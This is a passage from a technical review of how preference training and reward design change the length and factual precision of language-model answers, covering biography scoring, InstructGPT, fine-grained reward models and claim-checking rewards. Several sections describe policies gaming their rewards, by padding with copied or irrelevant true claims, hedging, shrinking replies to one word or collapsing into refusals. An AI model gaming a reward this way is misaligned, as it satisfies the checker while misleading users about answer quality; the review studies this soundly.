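Whether the longer biography is better depends on how much a false claim harms the reader. Suppose a correct claim adds 1 to a biography's value and an unsupported one subtracts $c$. The policy's biography is worth more than the SFT model's if $12.8 - 24.3c > 7.7 - 11.6c$, which means $c$ must be below about 0.4. It may be that low for someone who wants leads to check. For someone who will copy the biography into a programme note, $c$ is probably above 1, and all five models' biographies would then be worse than none.

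The policy also changed claims that the SFT model had made. One printed example is about Don Featherstone, the artist who designed the plastic pink flamingo and died in 2015. The SFT model gave his dates as 1935–2015, which has the right year of death. The AlpacaFarm policy gave 1921–1991, moved his birth from Connecticut to Los Angeles, and added a story about a flock of real flamingos in a Florida park. Two of the LoRA policies also had him die in 1991. (All four biographies contain errors, and Sun and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the fall in precision.)

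The reward model probably had little influence on which year the policy gave. It learned from preferences between answers to general instructions, so it could easily learn that fuller answers score better but had few chances to learn when Featherstone died. Preference training can raise raters' approval without making answers more correct. Over the same training, AlpacaFarm's win rate against an OpenAI model rose from 37% to 47%, according to simulated judges.

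The same pattern appears in a mathematical example, where the models had to verify that the product of two odd integers is odd. The SFT model replied "True." The AlpacaFarm policy and the LoRA policy without a penalty also judged the statement correct, but both added false arguments for it. The AlpacaFarm policy claimed that 2 and 1 are the only even numbers whose product is odd. The LoRA policy offered a proof in which $jk = (j-k)+(k-j)$, although the right-hand side always equals zero.

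### How reliable the precision scores are

Sun and colleagues give no margin of error for the precision scores. The SFT model's biographies contain about 3,500 claims and the AlpacaFarm policy's about 6,800. If these claims were independent, the 5.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, which widens the margin, but using the same people for every model narrows it. The fall to 34.5% is probably real, but the LoRA policies are only 0.3 to 1.5 points below the SFT model, which could be chance.

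The automatic checker, FActScore, is a bigger concern. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from generated biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict only 70% of the time, mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for instance, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

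Some of the 24 unsupported claims in the policy's average biography are therefore true. This error may affect longer biographies more, because once a model has covered a person's main facts, it may add claims about films, employers and places that the person's own page doesn't describe. If so, part of the measured fall in precision comes from the checker. Zhao and colleagues built a checker that searches Google for any claim Wikipedia doesn't support, and its verdicts matched people's 89% of the time. Nobody seems to have used it to rescore the 2023 biographies.

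### Precision falls with length even without PPO

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by having GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people at five target lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

They tested three explanations. One was that an early mistake leads to later ones. They altered the first sentence of each biography to make it false, which lowered that sentence's precision from 97% to 83%, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence, so early mistakes had almost no lasting effect. Another was that models become less accurate as the preceding text grows, but new text was about equally precise however much text came before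 it.

The explanation the evidence supported is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Precision dropped more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. In the unaltered biographies, precision was 97% in the first sentence, 92% in the second and about 91% on average after the first, which is consistent with the model starting with what it knows best.

This may explain the AlpacaFarm result. The reward model favours fuller answers, so PPO makes the policy write more, and a 7B model soon starts adding details it hasn't learned. The share of correct facts can then fall even if the policy hasn't become less accurate on any particular fact.

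It is harder to say how much of the fall in precision the extra length explains. The average biography grew from 121 tokens to 248 (roughly 90 words to 185), so the closest comparison is GPT-4o's fall of 2.3 points between 100 and 200 words. If LLaMA-7B loses the same 2.3 points, length explains a bit less than half of its 5.2-point fall. But GPT-4o is 94.5% accurate and LLaMA-7B only about 40%, so the loss in points may not be the same for both. If the loss is instead the same in log-odds, LLaMA-7B's precision would fall from 39.7% to about 31%, which is more than it fell. The GPT-4o results are therefore compatible with length explaining under half of the fall or all of it.

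### Does LoRA protect factuality?

Sun and colleagues conclude that PPO hurts factuality and that LoRA largely prevents the harm, perhaps because it acts as a regulariser, meaning something that keeps training from changing the model too much. To each frozen weight matrix $W$, LoRA adds the scaled product of two much smaller matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \Big(W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h_{\text{in}}.$$

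Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output of one layer's matrix. In LLaMA-7B, $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 17 million numbers. The matrices $A$ and $B$ have rank $k = 8$, so together they contain about 66,000. Sun and colleagues applied this method only to the attention layers, and the parameters they trained were equal in number to about 0.2% of the model's.

The LoRA policy with the KL penalty kept its precision at 39.4%, but this may be because its biographies were 77 tokens shorter than the AlpacaFarm policy's. If precision falls with length, shorter biographies should be more precise however the model was trained. No one compared the policies at matched lengths.

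The run without a penalty gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in precision is due to length, because its biographies were nearly as long as the AlpacaFarm policy's. From the SFT model to this run, length rose by 96 tokens and precision fell by 1.3 points. The other two LoRA runs lie within half a point of a straight line through these two results. Extending the line to the AlpacaFarm policy's 248 tokens predicts a precision of 38.0%, but the policy scored 34.5%. On this estimate, length accounts for about a third of the AlpacaFarm policy's fall in precision, and the rest comes from some other difference between it and the LoRA runs.

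LoRA may not be the cause of that difference. Sun and colleagues downloaded the AlpacaFarm policy, which another team had trained. It was trained for the equivalent of 40 of their PPO steps, compared with 100 for the LoRA policies, so longer training can't explain its lower precision. But other settings may have differed, and there was only one such policy, so its lower precision could also be due to an unlucky run. Sun and colleagues say a proper test of their view would require training all the weights without the KL penalty.

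How LoRA would protect factuality is also unclear. If it worked by keeping the policy's outputs close to the SFT model's, a run that moved further away should produce less precise biographies. The run without a penalty eventually reached about six times the KL divergence of a run with the standard penalty, but its biographies were only a point less precise, about what their extra length predicts. LoRA might instead protect the knowledge stored in the frozen weights, but these results don't test that.

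The strength of any such effect also depends on settings such as the scale $\alpha$, which Sun and colleagues set to 64 because the default of 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points. A smaller $\alpha$ limits how much the correction changes the model, and might well preserve precision by limiting what the policy learns.

A simple test would be to score only the first 19 claims in each biography. If the AlpacaFarm policy's first 19 claims were as precise as the SFT model's, the extra claims would explain the fall in precision. If they were less precise, PPO would have damaged the model's recall of facts it previously got right, as it seems to have done with Featherstone's year of death.

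### InstructGPT invented less than GPT-3 but more than the SFT model

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the InstructGPT models, includes the training stage between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of the two leaves out. The post reports TruthfulQA scores and, for tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, the share of outputs with invented information.

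| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced how often the model invented information by four fifths, but the models after PPO did so more than twice as often as the SFT model. The rise is larger using the paper's figure of 21% for InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, SFT made almost no difference, and the score doubled after PPO.

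Length may explain much of the rise in invention here too. Labellers marked whether each output contained any invented information, so an output with more claims had more chances to be marked. If an SFT output has a 7.8% chance of being marked, an output with twice as many equally reliable claims would have a chance of $1-(1-0.078)^2$, or 15%. That is close to InstructGPT's 17.2%, although InstructGPT's outputs may have contained fewer than twice as many claims.

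The preference data probably also contributed. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on those labels would penalise a small invention only lightly if the answer was otherwise helpful, just as some labellers of Reddit summaries accepted an error when the summary covered more of the post.

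The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because the policies didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained on the example answers for 16 epochs, while the policies started from a version trained on them for two epochs with some general text mixed in. Part of the gap between 7.8% and 17.2% may have existed before PPO began.

The higher TruthfulQA scores may also come from the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues had asked labellers to reward humility about what is known, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging. Hedging helps on questions designed to make a model repeat a myth confidently, but it doesn't stop the model from making things up. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then said that "some experts" believe eating a sock brings the brain out of its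 altered state.

Larger policies improved more on TruthfulQA, even with the same reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against one 6B reward model. With plain PPO, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 27% for the SFT model to 52% at 1.3B, from 25% to 57% at 6B, and from 27% to 75% at 175B. Perhaps the larger policies could already produce more of the right answers, and PPO only had to make those answers more likely. Trained models scored these answers. Human evaluators also found improvements over GPT-3, which the paper describes as small but significant.

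Changing the prompt could reverse the result. With the "I have no comment" instruction, the 6B PPO policy was truthful on 93% of questions, compared with 76% for the SFT model. But only 19% of the PPO policy's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 21% of the SFT model's.

### A fall in truthfulness that came mostly from fine-tuning

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got the opposite result on the same questions. They trained three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA-7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then applied either PPO, with a 6B reward model that was 69% accurate on held-out pairs, or direct preference optimisation. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods, and most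 of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning.

The 25% appears to be a relative drop, because the paper's other percentages are relative. A fall from 32% to 24% would count as 25%. The questions had four or five options, so guessing would get between 20% and 25% right. Models this small may not have scored far above that to begin with, and a 25% drop would mean much more for a model that started at 80%.

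The format adds noise because the model had to repeat the correct option in full, and the smallest model failed to repeat any option 8% of the time even before training. In the paper's sample, which asks whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the reply has the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

Supervised fine-tuning might reduce truthfulness by training a small model to imitate answers that contain facts it never learned. This is plausible here because the preferred replies in the Anthropic data came from another language model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage models to invent facts, and that reinforcement learning also contributes to false claims. Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes they measured. In the largest Pythia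 model, a few fine-tuning examples seem to have caused most of the loss of truthfulness, so removing them might have prevented much of it.

### Why the tests disagree

Two teams used TruthfulQA and got opposite results, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues let the models write their own answers, so a policy could score higher by hedging or declining to comment. Li and colleagues used multiple choice, which gives no credit for caution. The preference data also differed, since OpenAI instructed its labellers to reward humility.

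Li and colleagues' models were far smaller than the 175B InstructGPT, but size is a weaker explanation because Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3B PPO policy also improved a great deal. Separating the remaining causes would require training the same model on both sets of preferences and testing it in both formats.

The baseline also affects the conclusion. InstructGPT invented information half as often as GPT-3 but twice as often as the SFT model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, RLHF as a whole looks harmful compared with the base model, although PPO accounts for less of the harm than fine-tuning does. A claim that RLHF made a model more or less factual is hard to interpret unless it specifies the stage.

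The biographies test how many obscure details a model can recall before it starts guessing. Hedging helps little, and writing more hurts accuracy. A policy could avoid more myths and stay closer to a supplied text, yet still write worse biographies.

Preference training needn't reduce what a model knows, since accuracy on TriviaQA held steady in Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty. But a test with short answers wouldn't detect the main problem in the biographies, where the policy had room to add claims. No one seems to have published a repeat of the biography comparison using a current model before and after preference training. GPT-4o's precision of over 90% suggests that a current model would make far fewer errors in total, but only the finished model was scored, so the effect of preference training is unknown.

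## Separate reward models for relevance, facts and completeness

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence was false or what was missing. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark individual errors. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of error and used PPO to optimise a weighted sum of the three scores. Because they also changed the weights and removed one model at a time, their results show fairly directly how each reward affects length and factuality.

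### Marking errors instead of choosing answers

The questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. One asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. Wu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, so the policy had to find facts in them and report them, whereas the biographies tested what a model could recall without a source.

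They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The resulting SFT model then answered the other 2,853 training questions, and crowd workers marked three kinds of fault:

- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- statements that the passages contradicted or did not support
- information in the passages that the answer should have included.

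Workers did not check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Such text made up 76% of the marked spans, and factual errors made up the other 24%. Three quarters of the answers were missing information. Only about 1% of errors were incoherence, so the "relevance" results below are almost entirely about off-topic or repeated material and can't be compared with the human coherence ratings of the Reddit summaries.

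All three reward models started from Longformer, a small language model that can read long inputs. The relevance model labels each clause (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, and its input includes the passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, and was trained on pairs of answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

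On held-out answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on 14,981 pairs of whole answers compared by the same workers, but it predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question, so extra labour doesn't explain the difference. Workers agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better overall.

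### Where each reward lands

Instead of a single score at the last token, Wu and colleagues gave each token $t$ the reward

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{I}\big[t=T_j^k\big]\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $k$ indexes the reward models, $L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ scores, $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The policy therefore receives the relevance reward at the end of each clause, the factuality reward at the end of each sentence, and the completeness reward at the end of the answer. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Every token also receives its share of the KL penalty.

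One example in the paper answers the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence wrongly claims that it takes longer, and scores +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and scores +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality. A single preference score for the whole answer would be −0.35, which would penalize the correct explanation along with the false claim.

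The rewards add up over clauses and sentences, which has a large effect on length. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, an extra two-clause sentence that is true but irrelevant gets a reward of $0.5 - 2w_1$, where $w_1$ is the relevance weight. That is −0.3 when $w_1$ is 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. Without a relevance model, the policy gets the full 0.5 for every true sentence it adds, even if the sentence is irrelevant.

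Wu and colleagues tested the placement of rewards on its own, using a task with only one kind of error. They trained GPT-2 to continue text without toxic language, with an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version scored the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence by how much toxicity had fallen since the previous sentence, so the total reward differed only by a constant. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score at the end and to 0.081 with a score per sentence. The runs also used different KL penalties, chosen to keep fluency similar, so reward placement wasn't the only difference between them. Still, the result suggests that PPO works better when the reward shows where an error occurred, even if the total reward is the same.

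### Compared with a single preference score

According to workers who marked answers to 200 test questions, PPO with the ordinary preference model greatly reduced factual errors compared with the SFT model, but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. PPO with the three reward models reduced factual errors further. It also produced fewer relevance errors than either the SFT model or the preference-trained policy, although the improvement over the SFT model was small at best.

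The reward models' own scores on the full test set give the same ranking.

| | Clauses with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| PPO with one preference model | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| PPO with three models | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Supervised training on all the written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.04 |

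These scores are biased towards the three-model policy, because it trained against the same models that produced them. The human markings are better evidence, but they used the same error categories that this policy was trained on. When workers judged overall quality, they preferred the three-model policy on 30.5% of questions and the preference-trained one on 24.5%, with ties on the rest. That difference, 61 questions against 49, could easily be chance. The three-model policy's advantage in completeness, 19.5% against 9.5%, is less likely to be.

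The Canadian question shows how an answer can become more accurate and less relevant at once. The SFT model listed a single term for Arthur Meighen, from 1920 to 1926. Both PPO policies correctly listed two terms, from July 1920 to December 1921 and from June to September 1926. The preference-trained policy also added a sentence about when he led the Conservative Party, which the question didn't ask for.

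The last row of the table shows a model trained on carefully written examples, a comparison the summarisation work lacked. Each written answer took about 15 minutes, longer than marking errors, but the supervised model was less factual than the policy trained with three reward models, in both the human markings and the automatic scores. For a task with source passages, marking errors seems to be a better use of annotators' time than writing more examples.

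### Changing the weights and removing a model

Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the factuality and completeness weights fixed. The scores again come from the reward models, on test questions.

| Relevance weight | Mean tokens | Clauses with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
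| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Lowering the weight on the relevance reward made answers longer, more factual and more complete, but less relevant. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found this pattern in 24 of them. The direction of the change is expected, because a true but irrelevant sentence then receives a smaller penalty for irrelevance and the same reward for being true.

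Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. The next results are for the 500 development questions, so the figures for the standard setting differ slightly from those above.

| Reward models used | Mean tokens | Clauses with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | 96.7 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| All three | 101.8 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
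| No relevance model | 179.3 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| No factuality model | 78.1 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| No completeness model | 93.9 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers averaged 179.3 tokens, close to the 200-token limit. The share of factual sentences fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, even though the policy was still trained on factuality. PPO was maximising the sum of the factuality rewards, not the share of correct sentences, so longer answers could get more reward with a lower share. If sentences were about equally long in both runs, the total factuality reward was nearly 50% higher for the longer answers.

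Without the factuality model, answers shrank to 78.1 tokens. The policy tended to answer the question directly without drawing on the passages, and Wu and colleagues report many hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims). Removing the completeness model had the smallest effect on length, shortening answers by eight tokens.

One question asks what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia. The passages give only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, which included compensation, towing and scrapping. The policy trained with all three reward models described the wreck and reported that total correctly. The policy trained without the relevance model told the story of the salvage and gave the total twice. The one without the factuality model said in one sentence that raising the ship had cost $2 billion. The one without the completeness model left out the disaster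 and copied the delivery date of the sister ship, Costa Pacifica, as if it were the Concordia's.

The rewards also traded off against each other during a single run. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout. Stopping this run early would have produced a noticeably different policy from the same reward models.

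### Why longer answers were more factual

Across the weight settings above, longer answers were more precise, the opposite of the pattern in the biographies. This is mainly because the policy can add true sentences by copying from the supplied passages.

More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in the direct answer to the question rather than the background information around it. Suppose the sentence with the direct answer is right 60% of the time and each copied sentence is right 95% of the time. On average, 78% of the sentences are then correct in an answer with one copied sentence and 86% in an answer with three, even though the direct answer is equally reliable in both.

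Some of the measured gain seems to be dilution of this kind. If sentences were about equally long in all three weight settings, answers of 75 and 99 tokens contained about the same number of false sentences, and answers of 110 tokens contained about 15% fewer. But dilution can't explain the gain over the SFT model, because length rose by only five tokens while the number of false sentences fell by roughly 30%.

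The factuality model may have encouraged more copying than accuracy required. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of its mistakes and found that they often involved heavy paraphrases of a passage. If the model sometimes marks a correct paraphrase as false, copying is the safer way to earn the reward. Copied answers can also include more than a reader wants. Asked when the Rams football team went to St Louis, ChatGPT gave the year, 1995, in one sentence, while the three-model policy gave five sentences of team history starting in 1936. The longer answer is more complete under the annotation guidelines, which called for background, but someone who only wanted the date would prefer ChatGPT's.

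### More accurate reward models, worse policies?

A better reward model should presumably give a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, tested this on the same questions and found that it often didn't. (They are not the team behind *ODIN*.)

Researchers trained Longformer reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness for different numbers of steps, so their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these models to train three sizes of T5 with PPO, and scored the resulting policies with separate, highly accurate reward models. For every criterion and model size, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

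Chen and colleagues suggest that training against the most accurate reward models leads to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones let the policy explore more varied answers. The rewards only partly fit this explanation. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

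Answer length is another possible explanation. If rewards add up over sentences, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, a lenient factuality model, which rarely flags errors, rewards the policy for almost every sentence. The policy should then write more, and on these questions longer answers copied from the passages are more factual. A less accurate but more lenient reward model could therefore produce a more factual policy. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so this is a guess.

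The scoring is a bigger weakness. No people judged the answers, and the evaluation models have the same accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) that Wu and colleagues reported for theirs. A relevance model that misclassifies about three clauses in ten can't establish which of two similar policies is more relevant. However, shared errors should favour policies trained against the most accurate reward models, since those are presumably most like the evaluation models, so imperfect scoring isn't a simple explanation for the result.

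PPO runs may also vary by chance, in which case the best of a dozen runs will usually not be the one with the most accurate reward model, even if accuracy helps on average. The experiment used a small model (T5), one dataset, and reward models that all had the same architecture. The result is good evidence that held-out accuracy is an unreliable way to choose between reward models, but weak evidence that a developer should prefer a less accurate one.

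### Training on invented and corrected answers

The preference data can also be built so that factuality is the main difference between the two answers. In *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuned model that had not yet been through RLHF, such as Alpaca-7B, answered factual questions. GPT-4 listed the false claims in each answer, then rewrote it up to five times, until it found no more errors. The corrected answer was paired with the original and labelled as preferred. The reward model started from the same weights as the policy, so that the two had roughly the same knowledge.

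PPO training against this reward model reduced false claims in most cases. The table shows the share of answers with at least one false claim, followed by the average share of false claims per answer.

| Field | Alpaca-7B before | Alpaca-7B after | Vicuna-7B before | Vicuna-7B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 75.6%, 30.9% | 67.0%, 28.3% | 72.6%, 27.8% | 70.9%, 25.9% |
| Finance | 73.4%, 29.0% | 70.1%, 28.7% | 73.1%, 25.3% | 70.3%, 23.9% |
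| Science | 48.0%, 13.2% | 47.0%, 13.8% | 49.5%, 13.8% | 48.5%, 13.5% |
| Education | 78.8%, 28.9% | 64.0%, 26.3% | 70.8%, 27.6% | 68.3%, 25.4% |
| Open domain | 65.3%, 29.0% | 55.3%, 25.0% | 64.5%, 30.3% | 53.8%, 25.8% |

With about 200 test questions per field, changes of two or three points could be due to chance. The improvements on open-domain questions and Alpaca's improvement on education are clearer.

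Li and colleagues report that the answers also became more concise, with less irrelevant content, but they give no lengths. A difference between the two error rates supports this. For Alpaca on education, the share of answers with any false claim fell by 15 points, while the share of claims that were false fell by less than 3. Fewer claims per answer would have that effect. If claims were independent, the figures would imply a drop from about 4.6 claims per answer to 3.3. Real claims aren't independent, so these estimates are unreliable, but some of the improvement probably came from writing less.

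PPO with general preference data had the opposite effect on length. Correcting an answer often means deleting a claim, so the preferred answers were probably shorter on average, and a reward model could learn that brevity predicts the label. The accuracy gains have another weakness, since GPT-4 both corrected the training answers and judged the final ones. Its verdicts matched human annotations 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, but that check used ChatGPT's answers from before this training. A policy trained on GPT-4's corrections may have learned to avoid claims GPT-4 tends to reject, including some true ones.

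### Rewarding factuality without rewarding silence

Newer work often skips the learned reward model and checks claims during training. Precision alone is a risky reward, because a model can raise it by writing only what it is sure of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with this in mind:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{I}\big[y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

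$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that web search results support. The middle term rewards detail. The last term is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used sample answers to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before replying, then trained it with GRPO. They also cut the claim checker's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

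The +1 in the first term already penalizes very short answers. One correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.59, which is more than one correct claim but less than five, which score 0.83. The +1 therefore discourages only the shortest answers.

The averages over six sets of questions show what each term contributed. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the original model.

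| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
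| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that optimising precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but in this table rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims. The problem was that answers became less relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model in an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Wu and colleagues' run without a relevance model failed in much the same way. The main version of the reward therefore drops the detail term and keeps the comparison with the original model's answer.

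On FActScore's biography prompts, the main version raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. On the same kind of prompts, AlpacaFarm's PPO policy had added mostly unsupported claims. So reinforcement learning can make biographies more accurate and more detailed, even without source passages, when the reward depends on checking the claims.

A stricter reward shortened answers. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer a reward of 1 if every sentence was supported and 0 otherwise. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of being supported, a 5-sentence answer passes 77% of the time and a 20-sentence answer 36%, so writing less is an easy way to raise the reward. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and coverage of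 the points a good answer needs fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For a distilled 8B Llama model, claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

Wang and colleagues addressed this with a checklist of required and optional points for each question. Rewarding only the checklist raised the average number of claims in Qwen's answers to 36.0 and cut the share of fully supported answers to 10%. A mixed reward, with weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for the checklist and 0.1 for preference over the original answer, gave 27% fully supported answers, coverage of 0.50 and an average of 24.9 claims. Like Wu and colleagues' weighted sum, the mixed reward gives up some performance on each criterion to avoid a collapse on another. Wang and colleagues also gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to check.

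As another safeguard, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each correct claim a reward of 1 and subtracts a constant $\epsilon$ for every claim, right or wrong. A claim that is correct with probability $p$ then adds $p-\epsilon$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes excessive length and uses an ordinary preference model to keep answers readable.

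Independent tests have been less encouraging. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five published methods by retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each and running the same tests. With two exceptions on long answers, none improved significantly on the original model. One method used the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and 36% of the biographies written by the resulting model contained true claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. That model received only a tenth of the published training, so this doesn't refute the original result.

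Models also learned to say less with two of the other methods. FAITH, the only one of the five that uses PPO, rewards any reply contained in the reference answer, and its replies to long-form prompts shrank to one word. KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Several of Amatya and colleagues' runs collapsed into refusals.

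### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often reward them only for a correct final answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) links this kind of training to more hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 was truthful on 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the related model without the large-scale reasoning training. On a test of choosing the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a similar result for long answers. R1's precision was 10 points lower than V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B's.

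The simplest explanation is that the reward doesn't penalize a false step if the final answer is right. Li and Ng checked 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They also argue mathematically that rewards of 1 or 0 make learning unstable when correct answers are rare. If a fraction $p$ of answers is correct, the variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the square of its average to $p^2$, so their ratio is $(1-p)/p$, or 99 when $p$ is 1%. This instability explains why training might go badly, but not why it would make the model invent facts.

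Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models differ in other ways. Several of the reasoning models in the study had only been fine-tuned on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 is an exception to the increase in hallucination, scoring 62.4% on TruthfulQA against GPT-4o's 59.0%. So some models do hallucinate more, but final-answer rewards don't make this inevitable.

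Li and Ng's own training runs are better controlled. Li and Ng added a reward of 1 for each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports and −1 for each one it contradicts, and used these scores to adjust the updates sentence by sentence. This makes a false sentence less likely even when the rest of the answer is successful, much as Wu and colleagues' factuality reward penalises one sentence without penalising the rest. Compared with GRPO on the same data with only the final-answer reward, the method produced responses of similar length with clearly higher factuality scores.

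## Reward models of different sizes tested against a simulated judge

Most of the experiments so far used one or two reward models and evaluated the policy only at the end of training. Studying how a reward model's size affects over-optimisation requires measuring the true quality of answers at many points in many runs. Human judges are too expensive for this, and Stiennon and colleagues used them to assess over-optimised summaries from only a few policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its score for each answer as the answer's true quality.

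### A 6B reward model in place of people

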